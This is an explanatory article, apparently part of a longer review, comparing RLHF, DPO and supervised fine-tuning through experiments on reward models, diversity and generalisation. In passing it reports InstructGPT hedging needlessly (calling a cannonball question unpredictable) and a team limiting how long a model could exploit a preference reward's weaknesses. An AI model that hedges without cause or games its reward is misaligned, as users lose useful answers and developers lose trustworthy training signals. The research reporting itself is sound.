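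Another explanation is that DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference model. Its loss covers only responses in the dataset, so the policy's probabilities for everything else can drift. Theory supports this explanation, and the paper accepts that it contributes. But earlier studies had added an explicit KL penalty to DPO without closing the whole gap, and some methods with no reference model perform well.

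Adding the prompts from the SFT dataset nearly tripled the training set but barely changed the win rate. This is evidence against the idea that the extra samples make the search easier even though they contain no new information, as filling in more squares of a Sudoku makes it quicker to solve even when the original squares already determine the answer. If the samples helped in that way, more of them should have helped more.

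They also considered whether reward models are better at using varied data. The original comparisons involved summaries from many different models, so they built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose between them. Online DPO still improved the DPO model, but when it started from the SFT model, it only matched ordinary DPO. They found this unsurprising, since the reward model was just relabelling the same kind of samples. The result also fits a rival view that feedback on the policy's own responses is what helps, because ordinary DPO got such feedback from this dataset and no longer lagged behind online DPO.

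Swamy and colleagues reject that view because the labels for those samples come only from the reward model, and they don't see how such labels could help. Their objection is a reason to look for a mechanism by which the labels could help, but it isn't evidence that the samples don't matter.

A separate reward model predicted held-out choices better than an implied reward did, both on summaries of the kind it had trained on and on unfamiliar ones. The last rival explanation, that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses, therefore leaves open why two copies of one network, trained on the same comparisons, learned to judge with different accuracy.

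### Why the policy has more to learn

Swamy and colleagues prefer the explanation that many policies fit the data and the two methods choose among them differently. In the maze, comparisons of a few routes don't cover most of the cells. DPO has to consider every combination of directions that fits those comparisons. RLHF first finds a simple rule that fits them, then considers only policies that are optimal for that rule. If the true rule is simple, this excludes many wrong policies without any new information.

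This explanation works only if neural networks favour simple rules even when they could learn complicated ones. Much research suggests that they do, though researchers don't agree on why. But if every policy corresponds to a reward, why doesn't DPO find the simple rule too?

The answer is that a policy has to store the consequences of the rule at every token. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, write the best policy one token at a time as

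$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,e^{q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})/\beta}$$

For the final token, $q^*$ is just the reward for the finished response. For any earlier token it is

$$q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{q^*(s\mid x,y_{\le t})/\beta}\right]$$

where $s$ is the next token. The value of a token is therefore a kind of average over everything the reference model might write afterwards.

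Suppose that a correct explanation of a mortgage gets a reward of 2, an incorrect one gets 0, and $\beta$ is 1. After one opening word, the reference model writes a correct explanation 80% of the time, and after another, only 20% of the time. The formula gives the first word a value of 1.81 and the second 0.82, so the best policy multiplies the odds of the first over the second by about 2.7. A judge only has to tell a correct explanation from an incorrect one, while the policy has to learn such a value for every word at every position, and all of these values would change if the reference model assigned different probabilities.

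Shi and colleagues constructed a task with two-token responses to show that this can require more data. Each token has $d$ measurable features, but only $k$ of the first token's features affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, a method that exploits this sparsity can learn the reward with an error of order $k\log d/n$, while the error of DPO's implied reward is at least of order $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, $k\log d$ is about 69, so ignoring constants, learning the reward takes roughly a fourteenth of the data. The proof is for a task designed to show the difference, and the fast rate comes from an estimator that explicitly looks for sparse solutions. A computationally efficient version has a slower guaranteed rate, proportional to $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, and ordinary reward-model training uses neither estimator.

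Their experiments are closer to practice. They trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, once as a reward model and once with DPO. As comparisons became scarcer, the reward model was more accurate than the DPO model at picking both the better response and the safer one. This is fairly direct evidence for the second premise, though in a small model.

Learning a separate reward model can give better or worse results than DPO, depending on which network is limited. If the policy network is too limited to represent the best policy but the reward model can represent the true reward, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If the reward model is the limited one, DPO does at least as well and sometimes better, because it can fit the preferences directly while RLHF optimises for an inaccurate reward. Shi and colleagues proved both results, assuming unlimited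 data, and reproduced them by freezing parts of GPT-2. When both networks are too limited, either method can do better.

### Two cases where the advantage almost vanished

If simpler judging explains the gap, then making judging as hard as writing should remove it. Swamy and colleagues tried this in two ways.

They first cut the summaries to two words, using GPT-4o to write and rank the training pairs. A two-word summary requires almost no planning ahead, so writing one is about as simple as judging one. In this setting, online DPO improved on ordinary DPO by at most about 1 point.

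The other test kept the summaries at normal length and changed the reward to ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many of a summary's words appear in the same order in a reference summary. To judge summaries this way, a model would have to know the reference summary for each post, and if it knew that, it could write it out. Online DPO didn't improve the score. Another pass of ordinary DPO raised it slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

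These results are the best evidence for the hypothesis, because it predicted them and most competing hypotheses didn't. But each test changed more than the relative difficulty of judging. The policy wrote its 25 samples at a temperature of 0.1, so many of its two-word summaries were probably identical, which would leave the reward model few different summaries to choose from. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the reference summaries, so it was bound to score summaries of new posts poorly, and a poor reward model wouldn't help under any explanation.

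The size of the reward model mattered little, which is further evidence that judging summaries is simple. A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was no better. By contrast, doubling the size of the policy raised ordinary DPO's win rate by about 5 points. But a network's size is only a rough guide to the complexity of the rule it has learned, and the experiments did not measure that complexity directly.

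### Judging without being able to write

The strongest challenge is to the claim that DPO's implied reward is less accurate because the policy has to learn to write as well as judge. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that a policy can learn to judge without learning to write. The implied reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed from the reference model's, not on how large it is. Suppose the reference model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of solving a problem. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a policy can judge perfectly, giving every correct answer a reward 0.3 points above every incorrect one, while its own chance of solving the problem rises to no more than about 20 in a trillion.

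They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be extremely hard to find. After training on comparisons, the implied reward of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model scored the valid route higher in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. The same model produced no valid routes, even for networks in its training data.

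Implied rewards are usually worse, and Razin and colleagues trace this to how each kind of reward handles wording. A language model converts any text into a list of numbers, called a hidden representation, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. A separate reward model computes its score from the list for the whole response, so if training raises the score of "a loan for buying a home", the score of "a loan for buying a house" tends to rise too. An implied reward is computed from token probabilities, and "home" and "house" share a fixed total of probability at the same position, so raising one can lower the other.

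One experiment trained both a separate reward model and an implied reward to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four phrasings of each. Both were perfect on those phrasings. On paraphrases, the separate reward model was still perfect, but the implied reward preferred the right response only about 2% of the time.

They also trained six models with one to eight billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons from general chat. The table gives the share of pairs that each kind of reward ranked correctly, where guessing would score 50%:

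| Test responses | Separate reward model | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

This suggests a more concrete reason why a learned reward applies to responses nobody wrote. Pretraining has already placed different wordings of the same idea close together, so a judgement about one extends to the others, including wordings that a set of demonstrations can't cover. But the reward model lost almost 9 points of accuracy on reworded text, and it did worse than the implied reward on unfamiliar subjects. In a second experiment, after training on mathematics alone, both kinds were close to guessing on chat and code. A reward that works for many phrasings of a mortgage explanation may therefore fail on a question about tax.

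Razin and colleagues accept that easier judging may explain why policies trained with RLHF outperform those trained with DPO. They object only to using it to explain why the two kinds of reward differ in accuracy, which was one of the observations Swamy and colleagues cited in support of the hypothesis. However, the two-word test is hard to reconcile with the alternative explanation, that implied rewards rely on particular tokens. That reliance should reduce accuracy on short responses too, and Razin and colleagues' own proof that implied rewards can fail on unseen words uses responses one token long.

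### How far the evidence reaches

Other research supports the finding that new samples help. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reviews several studies in which DPO worked much better when developers collected new pairs from the updated model each round. One found that collecting new pairs only occasionally could beat fully on-policy training. Shi and colleagues cite comparisons with larger models in which RLHF beat DPO when the reward model was good, and one in which DPO beat RLHF when the reward model was weak. None of these results shows that simplicity is the cause.

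The controlled evidence for simplicity comes mostly from models of at most a few billion parameters summarising forum posts, with GPT-4o in place of human readers. Summaries of at most 53 tokens are a modest test of writing. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger advantage on tasks that need long plans, such as extended conversations or work with software tools, but they didn't test any.

Judging responses can be easier to learn than writing them, and a particular judge can still be bad at it. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "generation-verification gap" for a failure of judging that it aims to eliminate, rather than for the relative ease of judging. A model answers each question many times, and the gap is the share of questions with at least one correct answer minus the share for which a judge selects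 a correct one. If 90 questions in 100 have a correct answer among the samples and the judge selects one for 70, the gap is 20 percentage points. The success rates of the reward models and AI judges tested differed by up to 37.5 percentage points.

A preference for simple rules doesn't guarantee the right rule either. If labellers usually chose the longer explanation of a mortgage, "longer is better" would fit most of their choices and be much simpler than "correct, short and free of jargon". It would also apply to any response nobody has written.

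## What happened when RLHF was compared with supervised fine-tuning?

In published comparisons on open-ended tasks, such as summarising a post or answering a customer's request, judges have usually preferred the RLHF model's responses to the SFT model's, often by a wide margin. But the RLHF model had usually also received tens of thousands of extra preference judgements and much more computing time. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the whole pipeline works than evidence that better examples couldn't have done the same.

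### Summaries of forum posts

Stiennon and colleagues started with 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens written by its poster. They used these summaries as the demonstrations for SFT, then applied RLHF. To test the models, labellers chose between each model's summary and the original poster's.

The labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the posters' own 61% of the time, versus 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. A 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model did better still. When labellers rated overall quality out of seven, 45% of its summaries got full marks, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the posters' summaries.

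The RLHF model improved most on coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary included. In one post, a 20-year-old asks for tips for his first date, which involves a half-hour bike ride to the beach. The SFT model's summary mentions the beach and a girl he met a few days ago. The RLHF model's summary adds that he has never been on a date, that they're cycling there, and that he's nervous.

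The RLHF summaries covered more partly because they tended to be longer. Length explained about a third of the gap between the two 6.7-billion-parameter models. After an adjustment for length, labellers still preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time.

The quality of the human data probably explains some of the rest. The SFT model learned to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, while the RLHF model learned from paid labellers whom the researchers had trained and monitored. The comparison would have been fairer if the researchers had also paid these labellers to write summaries for the SFT model to learn from. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this, but collecting the comparisons had already taken thousands of hours of labellers' time, and they couldn't afford an equivalent set of good demonstrations.

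When tested on news articles, the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model did almost as well as a model of the same size that had trained on news summaries, even though it had no training on news and its summaries used about half as many tokens. This is weaker evidence than it sounds that RLHF had taught the model something general about summarising. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to the news dataset's own reference summaries, so a model trained to copy those references wasn't a very demanding comparison.

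### InstructGPT

The InstructGPT experiment was fairer in this respect, because the same team of contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the responses. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts weren't in the training data. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's responses to those of a supervised fine-tuned model of the same size 73.4% of the time.

The model might have merely learned the tastes of the people judging it, so Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group of labellers who had produced no training data. This group's preferences were similar to those of the original labellers. They also trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the labellers and tested them on the rest. The reward models predicted the new labellers' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training set.

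The human data still favoured RLHF in quantity, because InstructGPT had the rankings for 33,000 prompts on top of the SFT model's 13,000 demonstrations. It also used about twelve times as much computation, 60 petaflop/s-days against 4.9. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640.)

More computation on the same demonstrations probably wouldn't have helped much. The SFT model began to overfit after one pass through the data, meaning its loss on new demonstrations got worse. The team still trained it for 16 passes because people preferred the results, so they don't seem to have neglected the baseline. They didn't test an SFT model trained on two or three times as many demonstrations from the same contractors.

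In "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", OpenAI researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0. Labellers preferred these models to the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model less than 30% of the time, even though the SFT model had learned from only 13,000 prompts. The public collections contained mostly tasks that a program can mark, such as classification, whereas more than half of the prompts from OpenAI's customers asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

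RLHF also made the model worse in ways that the win rates don't show. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, and the team recovered part of the loss by mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning. InstructGPT also learned to hedge often. When it was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, one of its answers was that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims.

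### New kinds of prompt

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested whether RLHF's advantage holds on prompts unlike those in training. They trained the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the same Reddit summaries and comparisons, then tested it on Reddit posts and news articles. To study instruction following, they used existing models from the AlpacaFarm project, whose demonstrations came from an OpenAI model. They used GPT-4 to judge the outputs throughout.

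The RLHF model beat the SFT model on every test set, but it is less clear whether it handled unfamiliar prompts better. When the summarising models were tested on news instead of Reddit, their win rates against the reference summaries fell by similar amounts. The same happened when the instruction models were given a more varied set of requests. The SFT model's win rate dropped much further than the RLHF model's only on the hardest set, in which each request has several steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today.

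Another test separated the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning. The SFT model wrote 16 responses, and the reward model picked the best one. For summaries, this method did better than RLHF, so reinforcement learning wasn't necessary for the improvement. For instructions, it did worse than RLHF but still better than the SFT model alone. Kirk and colleagues didn't investigate why the ranking differed between the two tasks.

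All of these results depend on GPT-4's judgement, which they checked against people's on a small scale. Two people and GPT-4 each compared the models' summaries of 25 posts and 25 articles with the references. The table shows how often they preferred the model's summary:

| Summaries | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, SFT | 40% | 40% |
| Reddit posts, RLHF | 40% | 48% |
| News articles, SFT | 8% | 30% |
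| News articles, RLHF | 24% | 30% |

GPT-4 agreed with the people on 69% to 74% of individual choices, about as often as people agree with one another on this task. Kirk and colleagues considered this good agreement. But on news, the unfamiliar material, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summaries three times as often as the SFT model's, while people saw no difference between the two. With only 25 inputs, any of these percentages could easily be off by nine points or so, so the check can't establish or rule out that GPT-4 exaggerated RLHF's advantage on news.

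### Fewer different answers

Kirk and colleagues also sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much they varied. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post shared many more words and phrases than the SFT model's and were closer in meaning. A third measure, based on how often the summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. When the models responded to instructions, the researchers found no clear loss of diversity, but they suspected that their measures, which were designed for short texts, didn't work well on long responses. The experiment therefore provides evidence of reduced diversity only for summaries a sentence or two long.

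A model trained with RLHF may use fewer of the good ways to explain a mortgage than one trained with SFT. This result is awkward for defenders of RLHF, who point out that a question has many good answers.

The two claims are compatible. The complaint about SFT was that it makes a model reproduce one writer's arbitrary choices, and a model can avoid doing that while always giving the same good explanation. SFT pushes a policy to match the variety in its writers' responses, but a reward model gives a good response the same score whether or not the policy also produces others.

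Only the KL penalty discourages the policy from narrowing its output, and it doesn't do so very strongly. Suppose the SFT model is equally likely to write each of ten good explanations. A policy that always writes the same one is ten times as likely as the SFT model to produce it, so its penalty is $\beta\ln 10$. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used in their main experiments, that is about 0.12 points.

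Now suppose the reward model's scores for the ten explanations rise in steps of 0.1. According to the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller would prefer each explanation to the one just below it only 52.5% of the time. But the best policy under RLHF multiplies the odds of each explanation over the one below it by $e^{0.1/0.05}$, or about 7.4, so the top explanation ends up with roughly 86% of the probability. Tiny differences in score, which may only be errors in the reward model, are enough to remove most of the variety.

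On this account, a larger $\beta$ should preserve more diversity. But when Kirk and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 1, stronger penalties reduced the variety of summaries for a given post and generally made the summaries worse. So the formula for the best policy can't fully explain what happens in actual training. Kirk and colleagues didn't know whether the loss of diversity is inherent in RLHF or a fault of current methods.

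How much RLHF reduces the variety of responses depends on the prompt. Touvron and colleagues sampled 25 responses to each of ten factual and ten creative prompts from successive versions of Llama 2. As RLHF went on, the responses to factual prompts became nearly identical, even at high temperatures, while the responses to creative prompts, such as a request for a poem, kept much more of their variety. Most users would be happy with that, since a factual question usually has one correct answer. However, twenty prompts is a small sample, and the measure counted overlapping words, so it could miss poems that make the same point in different words.

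A person who asks once for an explanation of a mortgage loses nothing if the model gives other people the same explanation. Lack of variety is a more serious problem for someone who wants twenty different story ideas or a wide range of hostile prompts for testing another model. Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may be the better choice for uses like these.

### A 2026 pipeline with RLHF at the end

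The models in these experiments are now old, and developers have since added many stages between SFT and RLHF. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent pipeline at Amazon in unusual detail. The pipeline started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public pretrained model that uses 12 billion of its 106 billion parameters for each token.

Their SFT stage ran for about 13 days on 512 GPUs and used 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets. Other language models had written many of the responses. The SFT model already beat GLM-4.5-Air, the finished model from the developer of the base model, on four of five benchmarks. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the SFT model scored 57.8% and GLM-4.5-Air scored 33.6%. GLM-4.5-Air's training had included reinforcement learning, so SFT on good enough examples can beat another developer's full pipeline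 on some tasks.

Six stages of reinforcement learning followed, covering reasoning, programming contests, following instructions, and three kinds of tool use: customer service and similar tasks, software repair, and web search. Most of the rewards were verifiable, though AI judges supplied some.

The team put the rewards that are hardest to cheat first and RLHF's preference reward last, to limit how long the model could learn to exploit that reward's weaknesses. They included RLHF because responses had been growing longer without becoming more useful, and because no earlier stage had explicitly checked the final response for harmful or incoherent content.

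For this stage, the team used an existing open reward model with eight billion parameters rather than collecting new human judgements. It scored the policy's responses to 75,815 prompts from a public dataset, with a deduction for excessive length. Experiments with other prompts had damaged some of the model's abilities. The final model came from iteration 29 of the run.

They measured the effect on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult open-ended prompts with a separate section for creative writing. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, compared each response with one from an early version of GPT-4. The table gives the win rates, along with those of two other models that the team tested in the same way:

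| Model | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air before RLHF | 83.1% | 38.6% |
| Rufus-Air after RLHF | 89.1% | 53.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 55.0% | 60.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 74.5% | 61.5% |

The 14.4-point gain in creative writing is large for such a short training stage. A preference reward ought to help most with this kind of task, because no program can check whether a story is good. Scores on the mathematics and instruction-following tests that the team monitored during the run changed by at most 1.3 points.

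The final creative writing score was still below GLM-4.5-Air's 60.3%. Both models came from the same base, so Amazon's later training must have been worse for creative writing, even with RLHF. Chang and colleagues note that they hadn't tried a reward model tuned for style.

The result is also hard to use as a comparison with SFT, because the model had already been through the six other stages of reinforcement learning before RLHF, and the team reports no Arena-Hard score for the SFT model. SFT may have left the creative writing score at about 38.6%, and RLHF then improved on it. Or months of rewards for correct answers and working code may have made the model's prose worse, and RLHF then reversed some of the decline. In that case, the SFT model might have written just as well as the model after RLHF.

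Chang and colleagues used only one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, for the benchmark. If it and the reward model both give higher scores to a style that people don't care about, part of the gain would come from that style. The researchers also tracked the reward model's scores on Arena-Hard prompts during training, so the benchmark wasn't entirely separate from development.

### Where developers still use preference rewards

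Rufus-Air's designers used the preference reward only for qualities that they had no program to check. A model whose tasks can all be checked may not need a preference reward. The software company JetBrains trained Mellum 2 with verifiable rewards and no RLHF, because every prompt in its reinforcement learning data had an unambiguous test of correctness. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says this avoided a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". JetBrains could do this by choosing prompts that had such tests. A developer of a general assistant can't do that to the same extent, because users will ask for advice, jokes and explanations of mortgages.

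At least one leading developer still pays people for their preferences. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of Anthropic's crowd workers, along with safety evaluation and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The card describes the later stages of training only in general terms, as fitting the model's behaviour to the values in the company's constitution. It doesn't explain whether the workers' choices train a reward model, or how much influence they have compared with AI feedback and verifiable rewards. Collecting preferences is therefore weak evidence of how much Anthropic relies on classic RLHF.

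### The missing baseline

To find out whether a developer with a fixed budget should spend it on comparisons or on better examples, researchers would have to give the SFT model as much human work and computation as the RLHF model.

InstructGPT's RLHF training required considerable extra human work. If a contractor needed 20 minutes to write a demonstration and 10 minutes to rank a set of responses, the 33,000 rankings would have taken as long as 16,500 more demonstrations, enough to more than double the SFT dataset. These times are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The 73.4% win rate is high enough that the extra demonstrations could have narrowed the gap without closing it.

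Computation is harder to match, because there are several reasonable ways to use it. Twelve times the computation could have been used to train a bigger SFT model, or to generate many samples per prompt and choose among them. In the Reddit experiment, an SFT model ten times larger still didn't catch up, which suggests that size alone is a poor substitute for feedback, although the larger model was still trained to imitate the same Reddit users.

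Rufus-Air's RLHF stage used no new human work, so a fair alternative would have been to use the same GPU time to fine-tune the model on well-written stories and conversations from a stronger model. Stiennon and colleagues expected comparisons to have the greatest advantage on tasks where a good demonstration takes a lot of skill or time to produce. That advantage may be much smaller when a stronger model can easily write the demonstrations.

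## Can more or better examples close the gap?

Training a model to copy examples can work as well as reinforcement learning, at least on tasks with checkable answers. But in the experiments where it did, the examples came from an unusually good source: a program that already had the answers, a strong reasoning model, or a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

Nearly all of this research uses verifiable rewards and no learned reward model, so it bears on RLHF only by analogy.

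### Changing the rules at test time

Most of these papers argue about the claim that Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made in their title, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. The team trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, which reads images as well as text, on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 under the rules given in the test prompts. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "northeast", but the test required relative directions such as "left" or "slightly right".

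Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computation. The table shows success under the new rules. For navigation, it gives the share of individual steps that were correct:

| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
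| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The SFT result resembles the problem with mortgage examples that all describe fixed-rate loans. Every SFT example followed the same rule, so a model could copy them perfectly while ignoring the rule in the prompt. A score of 1.3% makes sense if the model kept answering "northeast" when only "left" and "right" were accepted. Reinforcement learning also used only one rule in training, so it could have taught the same shortcut, but it evidently did so to a much smaller extent.

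The slogan leaves out how much reinforcement learning depended on SFT. When Chu and colleagues skipped SFT in the card game, every run failed, because the untuned model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checker couldn't extract an answer. Reinforcement learning also couldn't fix a model that SFT had overtrained. Much of the gain in the card game came from letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the checker. Reinforcement learning added 6.0 points under the new rule when the model had up to ten attempts, but only 0.5 when it had one.

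### As many examples as reinforcement learning used

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest challenge to the slogan in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They point out that these comparisons usually give SFT far less data. If a developer runs reinforcement learning on 17,000 problems and samples eight responses to each, the model trains on about 138,000 responses, whereas a typical SFT dataset has one correct answer per problem.

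They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on maths problems and tested it on 12 benchmarks in other areas, such as science, planning and flight booking. The reinforcement learning algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout relative to others for the same prompt. The SFT examples came from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, and from the model that reinforcement learning had just produced.

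On mathematics itself, one correct answer per problem was enough for SFT to match reinforcement learning. Outside mathematics it wasn't:

| Training | Number of responses | Average outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 138,000 | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's answers | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT on a mixture, 70% from the RL-trained model | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
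| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's answers | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT on a mixture, 90% from the RL-trained model | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

Hou and colleagues had to include wrong answers to reach 138,000 examples. They first matched the roughly 39,600 correct rollouts that reinforcement learning had produced, which brought SFT close to reinforcement learning. They then added about 98,600 responses with wrong final answers, and the average score rose even though these made up over 70% of the examples.

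Their explanation is that a solution with a wrong answer usually contains a lot of good reasoning. One AI judge rated the steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of a sample of these responses, and another in 82%. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong responses with new correct ones didn't help either (43.4 against 43.7).

A model trained on a smaller set of examples, repeated enough times to use the same computation, did worse than one trained on the full set. Extra computation therefore doesn't explain the improvement from adding examples.

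The results are stronger evidence that SFT matched reinforcement learning than that SFT beat it. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so SFT's lead of 0.6 could easily be due to chance. That error also leaves out the variation between training runs, which was too expensive to measure. When the experiment was repeated with another model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and reinforcement learning scored 42.5.

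### Rare ways to solve a problem

Hou and colleagues suggest that additional solutions to the same problem help with science questions because larger datasets cover more of the rare solution methods. They had a language model label the methods in each response, which produced a list of 138, from factoring to the pigeonhole principle. Of these, 101 appeared at least 100 times with one response per problem from the RL-trained model, compared with 132 with eight responses per problem.

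They then built a training set from solutions that used only the common methods. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, the resulting model used rare methods 455 times, 40 of them in correct answers. A model trained on the unrestricted set used them 550 times, 108 of them in correct answers. So the examples affect which methods a model tries, but we can't tell from these counts how much of the overall improvement came from rare methods.

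They also proved a theorem about a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Each question has $K$ correct answers, each reached by a different method, and the prompt contains cues that point to the methods. In training, a prompt usually contains many cues, so any of the $K$ answers will do. In the test, it contains the cue for only one method, and only that method's answer counts. Let $p_k$ be the share of a question's SFT examples that use method $k$. After training:

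- Reinforcement learning gives the required answer with an error of order $1/K^3$, whichever method the test needs.
- SFT does equally well on methods with $p_k\ge 1/\log K$.
- On methods with $p_k\le 1/K$, SFT gives the required answer a probability of at most one half.

Reinforcement learning succeeds here because its reward is the total probability of all the correct answers, which doesn't favour common methods over rare ones. SFT has to match the proportions in its examples, so it strengthens the common methods most.

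With 1,000 methods, the good guarantee is certain to apply only to a method that makes up at least about 14% of the examples, and at most six methods can be that common. The bad case applies to methods that make up less than 0.1%. The theorem therefore supports changing the mixture of examples more than it supports collecting more from the same source. Eight times as many responses from one model will contain more rare methods, but each method's expected share stays the same.

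The proof also idealises reinforcement learning. The network starts out treating all the cues equally and ends up using every method equally often. Real training uses a limited number of samples, and in the experiments on Reddit summaries, RLHF made the responses less varied.

### Two reasons for caution

In the main experiment, 90% of the examples in the best mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-8B-Base, half did. Because SFT trains a model to match the source of its examples, enough samples from an RL-trained model should bring it close to that model's performance, and a result of 43.7 against 43.8 is roughly what successful copying would produce. Hou and colleagues prefer not to call this distillation (training one model to imitate another), because they controlled the mixture of right and wrong answers and tested on other subjects. Still, a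 developer has to run reinforcement learning first to get these examples.

The other reason is that some of the scores look wrong. Questions in MMLU-Pro have up to ten options, so guessing should score about 10%. SFT on one answer per problem from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%, and some of the mixtures did no better, while reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. Scores so far below chance probably mean that the marking program couldn't find an answer in the expected form, not that the model reasoned badly.

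Without MMLU-Pro and a closely related test, MMLU-Pro+, reinforcement learning averages 44.7 on the other ten benchmarks, and SFT on the 70% mixture, with only one answer per problem, averages 44.5. Most of the gap that the larger datasets closed was therefore on two overlapping tests where answer format seems to have been a problem. Hou and colleagues report only overall averages for the larger datasets, so it's unclear whether the extra examples improved the model's reasoning or taught it to finish its answers properly. The counts of rare methods in correct answers came from the same two tests.

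### Longer training and fuller reasoning

SFT can also look worse than it is if training stops too soon. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems, with answers from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B. Each answer included the stronger model's long reasoning before its solution. After one pass through the data, maths scores had risen, but several other scores had barely moved or had fallen. Results like these are the usual evidence that SFT doesn't generalise. When the researchers continued for eight passes, most of the scores that had dropped recovered and ended above the starting model's.

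Response length did the opposite, rising sharply early in training, when the model tended to explore one unproductive path after another, and falling as accuracy improved. Ren and colleagues think the model learned to write at length before it learned to reason well.

They also varied the examples. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after eight passes:

| Training examples | Maths (AIME 2024) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) |
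|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| Maths with full reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Human-written solutions to the same problems | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 |
| A number game with full reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 |

The human-written solutions made the model worse at all three. Many were short or skipped steps, so this isn't a fair test of what careful writers could do. In Countdown, the number game, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. This takes almost no mathematical knowledge, but the examples show many rounds of trying something, checking it and going back. The model apparently learned to do the same on other problems.

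A weaker model, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, benefited much less from the same examples. It barely improved or got worse, even on maths, and continued to write very long responses.

Repetition helped more here than it did for Hou and colleagues, probably because these examples, with up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning each, are harder to learn. With the same batch size and number of updates, a model trained for eight passes on 2,500 examples scored 59.9% on the science test, compared with 46.8% for a model trained for one pass on 20,000. More varied examples still helped, since eight passes through all 20,000, in larger batches, gave the best result.

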